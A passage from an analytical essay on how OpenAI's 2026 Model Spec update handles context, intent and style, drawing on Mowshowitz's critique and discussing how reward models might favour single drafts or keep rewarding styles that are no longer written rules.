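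Other additions are more relevant to purpose. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the spec on using conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. One of the five values, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms. Genre conventions are largely such norms, so a model that followed the spec would follow the conventions of a notice when writing one for the council, even if the officer usually liked a chatty style.

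*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes safeguards against reading too much into context. The model should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possibilities where it can, or ask. The document also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". These instructions fit the worked example above, in which a confident wrong guess did more damage than no guess.

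Covering the possibilities could still go wrong. For Mill Lane, it might mean offering both a notice for the officer and a note for the resident, or writing a single text that partly suits each. A reward model that gives one score to one text would tend to favour the single text, unless its developers trained it to reward a choice of drafts or a short question.

Mowshowitz also argues that many of the revision's new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A reward model trained on similar examples would have the same weakness. He also objects that OpenAI treated "Love humanity", "Be curious" and similar guidance as style and no longer gives them their own sections, because he thinks they are about much more than style. Style can be hard to separate from purpose in particular genres too, since warmth is a matter of style in a recipe but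 a large part of what a condolence letter is for.

Deleting a style rule from a document doesn't remove the style from a model. If the raters still like bullet points, or the example answers still contain them, training will keep rewarding them even without a written rule. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI says its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".
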